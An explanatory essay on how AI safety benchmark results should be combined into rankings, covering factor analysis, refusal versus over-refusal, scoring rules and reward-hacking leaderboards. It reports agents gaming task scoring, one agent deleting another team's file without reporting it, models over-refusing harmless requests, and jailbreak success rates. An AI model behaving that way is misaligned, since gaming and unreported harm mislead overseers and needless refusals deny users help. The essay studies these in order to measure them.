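*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest study of how safety tests relate to each other. The researchers collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. They used IRT to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete results, they then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying variables that could produce the observed correlations between tests.

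One factor explained 47% of the variation in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. In the capability studies described earlier, a single factor explained between 75% and 90%. The methods are not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a general factor is much weaker in safety than in capability.

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other |
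| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Refusal strictness, or how readily a model refuses harmful requests, was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01) and moderately related to contextual harm (0.65). Some individual tests were negatively correlated. For example, models that did better on AHB, a test of harmful requests, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA (−0.56).

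Benchmark names are a poor guide to these groups. Do-Not-Answer collects requests that a model should refuse, yet its results belong with those of TruthfulQA rather than HarmBench. An average of all eight tests would give extra weight to refusal simply because more of the tests measure it.

It is more certain that one factor is not enough than how many are needed. Some statistical criteria favour three factors and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion. The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC are scored by searching the answers for set phrases, so a model with unusual wording could gain or lose on both. The sample also includes few of the strongest closed models, whose scores may correlate differently across benchmarks.

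The tests also differ in how much their results change on a repeat run. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reran the same items on hosted models, the typical model's verdict changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but 25% of TruthfulQA items. The TruthfulQA grader measures how similar an answer is to reference answers and applies a cut-off, so a small change in wording can reverse a verdict. Many of these changes may cancel out in the total score, but someone compiling a ranking cannot assume that one repeat run is equally reassuring for every component.

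### What an average of refusal and over-refusal measures

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their results correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlation with the other two is between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more of the harmful requests usually also refuse more of the harmless ones.

An equally weighted composite of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench can have a correlation of at most 0.97 with each of them, according to the ceiling formula from the discussion of category weights. If the compiler instead combines either one with OR-Bench-Hard, the ceiling is between 0.34 and 0.41. The resulting ranking is an equally poor guide to how well a model refuses harmful requests and how well it avoids needless refusals.

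A stricter model gains on one test and loses on the other, so strictness largely cancels out in such an average. The average therefore mostly measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which is arguably what a user wants to know. But a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 50% of harmless ones gets the same average as a model that refuses 50% and answers 90%, although they would behave very differently in use.

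The cancellation also makes the ranking noisier. Suppose two tests each have a variance of 1 across models, 5% of which is measurement error. If the tests have a correlation of 0.7, their average has a variance of 0.85, of which 3% is error. If the correlation is −0.7, the average has a variance of only 0.15, of which 17% is error. The amount of error is the same in both cases, but the real differences between models are much smaller in the second.

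Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to reproduce composite rankings from only 25 items, chosen one at a time based on each model's earlier answers. Recovery is the rank correlation between the short test's ranking and the full composite's, measured on models not used to design the short test.

| Composite | Average correlation between its tests | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
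| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| The same three, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight benchmarks | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard means giving credit for refusals instead of answers, so that all three tests point in the same direction. With 25 randomly chosen items, this raised recovery for the composite of all eight benchmarks from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method for choosing better items produced.

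This is good evidence that composites of opposed tests need more items to give a stable order. It does not justify publishing the reversed version, which gives models higher scores for refusing harmless requests. The reversed composite is more reproducible because it ranks models by strictness, but few people would call the strictest model the safest or the best.

The two-model example can illustrate the choice. Suppose the imported items are harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and the in-house items are harmless ones, which it should answer. Model A refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 50% of the harmless ones, while Model B refuses 84% and answers 58%. B leads by 71 to 70 when the compiler averages by source. If the compiler reverses the scoring of the in-house items, so that refusals count as correct, A leads by 70 to 63 because it refuses more requests of both kinds.

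Neither average reflects how common or how serious each mistake is. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones that look harmful. A would answer 10 of the harmful requests and B 16, but A would refuse 4,950 of the harmless ones and B 4,158. Choosing A prevents 6 harmful answers but causes 792 more needless refusals, so A is the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than 132 needless refusals. Test scores can't determine whether it is, and the answer may well be yes for help with weapons but no for mild rudeness.

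### Scoring by distance from an ideal

Some compilers change the aggregation rule so that a high score in one area cannot easily make up for a low one in another. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, ranked 26 models on safety and capability together. Their safety score draws on 57 datasets, and they combine it with the capability score by measuring how far a model is from a perfect result on both:

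Score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

Here x is the safety score and y the capability score, both between 0 and 1. Li, Han and colleagues compare this rule with the plain mean and the root mean square. All three rules can apply to the two-model example if the imported score stands for safety and the in-house score for capability.

| Rule | Formula | Model A (0.90 and 0.50) | Model B (0.84 and 0.58) |
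|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (x + y) / 2 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Root mean square | √((x² + y²) / 2) | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Distance from the ideal | 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2) | 63.9 | 68.2 |

A ranks first under the root mean square because squaring gives extra weight to very high scores. The distance rule squares the shortfalls instead, which gives extra weight to A's 50% and increases B's lead from 1 point under the plain mean to 4.3 points. If the compiler also weights the two squared shortfalls unequally, A comes first only when the imported items have more than 82.5% of the weight, compared with 57.1% under the plain mean.

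The rule makes it harder to hide a weakness, and because the ideal is fixed, adding other models cannot change the order of A and B. But it gives more influence to whichever test is harder. For a model with 90% on safety and 50% on capability, one more point of capability raises the total five times as much as one more point of safety. On *Libra-Leaderboard*, about a third of the safety tasks had average scores above 90%. If easy tasks raise most models' safety scores well above their capability scores, the rule would mainly reward capability, even though it is intended to promote safety.

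### Grades and omitted categories

Another option is to report grades instead of ranks. Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, gives each model one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each of twelve kinds of hazard. Models with the same grade are tied, so a small difference in scores usually has no effect. The hazard grades also show where a model is weak.

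If models are graded instead of ranked, the results are still unstable for models near a grade boundary. Suppose a grade requires a model to refuse at least 85% of requests, and Model B's true refusal rate is 84%. On 600 requests, its score has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so it would earn that grade in about a quarter of tests. A compiler can reduce this problem by reporting how close each model is to a boundary, although that restores some of the detail that grades were meant to remove.

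A compiler can also leave out hazard categories. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report by a team at Alibaba on its own content-safety models, gives two averages for an in-house test of how well models recognise prohibited content. One covers all five categories, and the other leaves out spam and flooding. The scores are macro F1, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

| Model | Spam and flooding | All five categories | Place | Without spam and flooding | Place |
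|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuvion-32B | 57.2 | 86.8 | 1 | 94.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 85.6 | 2 | 88.5 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 72.8 | 85.3 | 3 | 88.4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 85.2 | 4 | 89.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 51.5 | 83.1 | 5 | 91.0 | 3 |
| Yuvion-8B | 41.9 | 82.8 | 6 | 93.1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.7 | 82.4 | 7 | 84.1 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.8 | 81.9 | 8 | 88.2 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9 | 77.0 | 9 | 81.1 | 9 |

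Dropping the category reverses the order of 10 of the 36 model pairs, for a tau of 0.44. The leader stays the same, but its margin over the best model from outside the Yuvion family grows from 1.2 points to 3.2. One category out of five has this much influence because its scores range over 34 points, while the models' averages on the other four range over 13, and because models that do well on it tend to do worse on the rest (the correlation across these nine models is about −0.5).

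The Yuvion team has a reasonable argument for the second average. Ordinary messages on shopping sites can look like spam, so the correct label is often unclear. But the team wrote the test, built the leading model and benefits from the omission, so readers have reason to be cautious. Publishing both averages lets readers judge the effect of the omission.

A second test in the same report uses violations rewritten to evade a moderation model. Yuvion-8B ranked last of nine models on spam in the first test but first of six in the second. This may be because it flags too many messages as spam. The first test penalises false alarms, while the second contains only violations, so a model that flags too much would do badly on the first and well on the second. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard conflict in the same way.

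### The case for one number

A buyer choosing a model, or a regulator deciding which models need closer inspection, cannot easily act on dozens of separate results. If a compiler does not combine them, readers will do so themselves, probably with weights they never state. A published formula at least lets outsiders recalculate the ranking and argue about it.

Some safety gaps are also too large for a rerun to reverse. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's scoring without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

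If the 25 scenarios are a random sample and, in the worst case, each model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, the 62-point gap has a standard error of roughly 10 points at most. The gap is therefore more than six standard errors wide, and these two models would almost certainly rank in the same order on new scenarios of the same kind.

Changing the definition of cheating could alter the rates more. Faisal reports that in one of the test's scenarios, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Another grader might call this carelessness rather than cheating. But the order would reverse only if a new definition reclassified most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating or counted much more of Astra's behavior as cheating.

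The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. This gives some independent support that such behaviour is common and makes it less likely to be peculiar to Gray Swan's scenarios, though it does not confirm Gray Swan's ranking of models.

The tracker's results for three recent models also suggest that weights sometimes do not matter. The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons.

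| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Astra has the lowest rate in every column and Neon the highest, so any positive weights would rank the three models in the same order. This is weak evidence for one argument in favor of a single ranking, that careful developers tend to do well on several kinds of safety at once. It covers only three models and three tests, and two of the tests measure nearly the same thing.

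### The case for separate scores

Large gaps on one test support a ranking for that behaviour, not for safety as a whole. Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate is no evidence about whether it is truthful or refuses too much. The order of models with close scores on the same test is also uncertain. Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 0.3 points on reward hacking, but the same worst-case calculation gives a standard error of up to 2.7 points.

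Reporting a gap as a ratio can make it seem more certain than it is. In July 2026, the security nonprofit FAR.AI announced a public ranking of models' safeguards under the headline *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). A ratio depends heavily on the smaller rate. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as Astra, but if Astra's true rate were 1.6% instead of 0.8%, the ratio would fall to 39, while the difference between their rates would shrink by less than a percentage point.

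A plain average of failure rates would also give reward hacking a large effective weight, because models can differ by 60 points on it. The three models in the table differ by at most 4.3 points on chemical misuse, but a reader may care far more about that difference, because one successful attempt to get help with a weapon could do more damage than thousands of botched office tasks. Rescaling the tests to the same spread would not solve this, because the spread of scores does not measure harm.

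Missing results also make it hard to produce a single ranking. Gray Swan lists 54 models for each of the two misuse tests but only 20 for reward hacking. It has results for Astra on 16 of its 17 benchmarks and for Gemini 4 Neon on 8, so their averages would cover different tests. Gray Swan reports its findings by benchmark and by model, which avoids this problem but leaves readers to combine the results.

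Even a complete composite can hide a specific weakness. GPT-4 Turbo came third of the nine models on direct HarmBench requests, but Kaiyom and colleagues singled it out for poor results on BBQ, which tests social bias. A company that screens job applications would need to know about the BBQ result. Kaiyom and colleagues also warn that HELM Safety cannot certify any model as safe, because it covers only some risks and tests each only to a limited depth.

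Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that compilers report separate scores wherever benchmarks measure different abilities, justify the weights of any average, and check whether a new benchmark adds anything to the existing ones. Compilers could still combine tests that agree, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The evidence is strongest against averaging refusal with over-refusal, because the two conflict in the correlations between tests, the factor analysis and the recovery of composites. It is weaker on how many separate scores a compiler should publish.

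Separate scores let a buyer set a minimum for each behaviour instead of choosing weights. In the two-model example with harmful and harmless requests, a buyer who requires a model to refuse at least 85% of harmful requests would accept only Model A. One who requires a model to answer at least 55% of harmless requests would accept only Model B. A buyer with both requirements would reject both models, which no ranking of the two can show.
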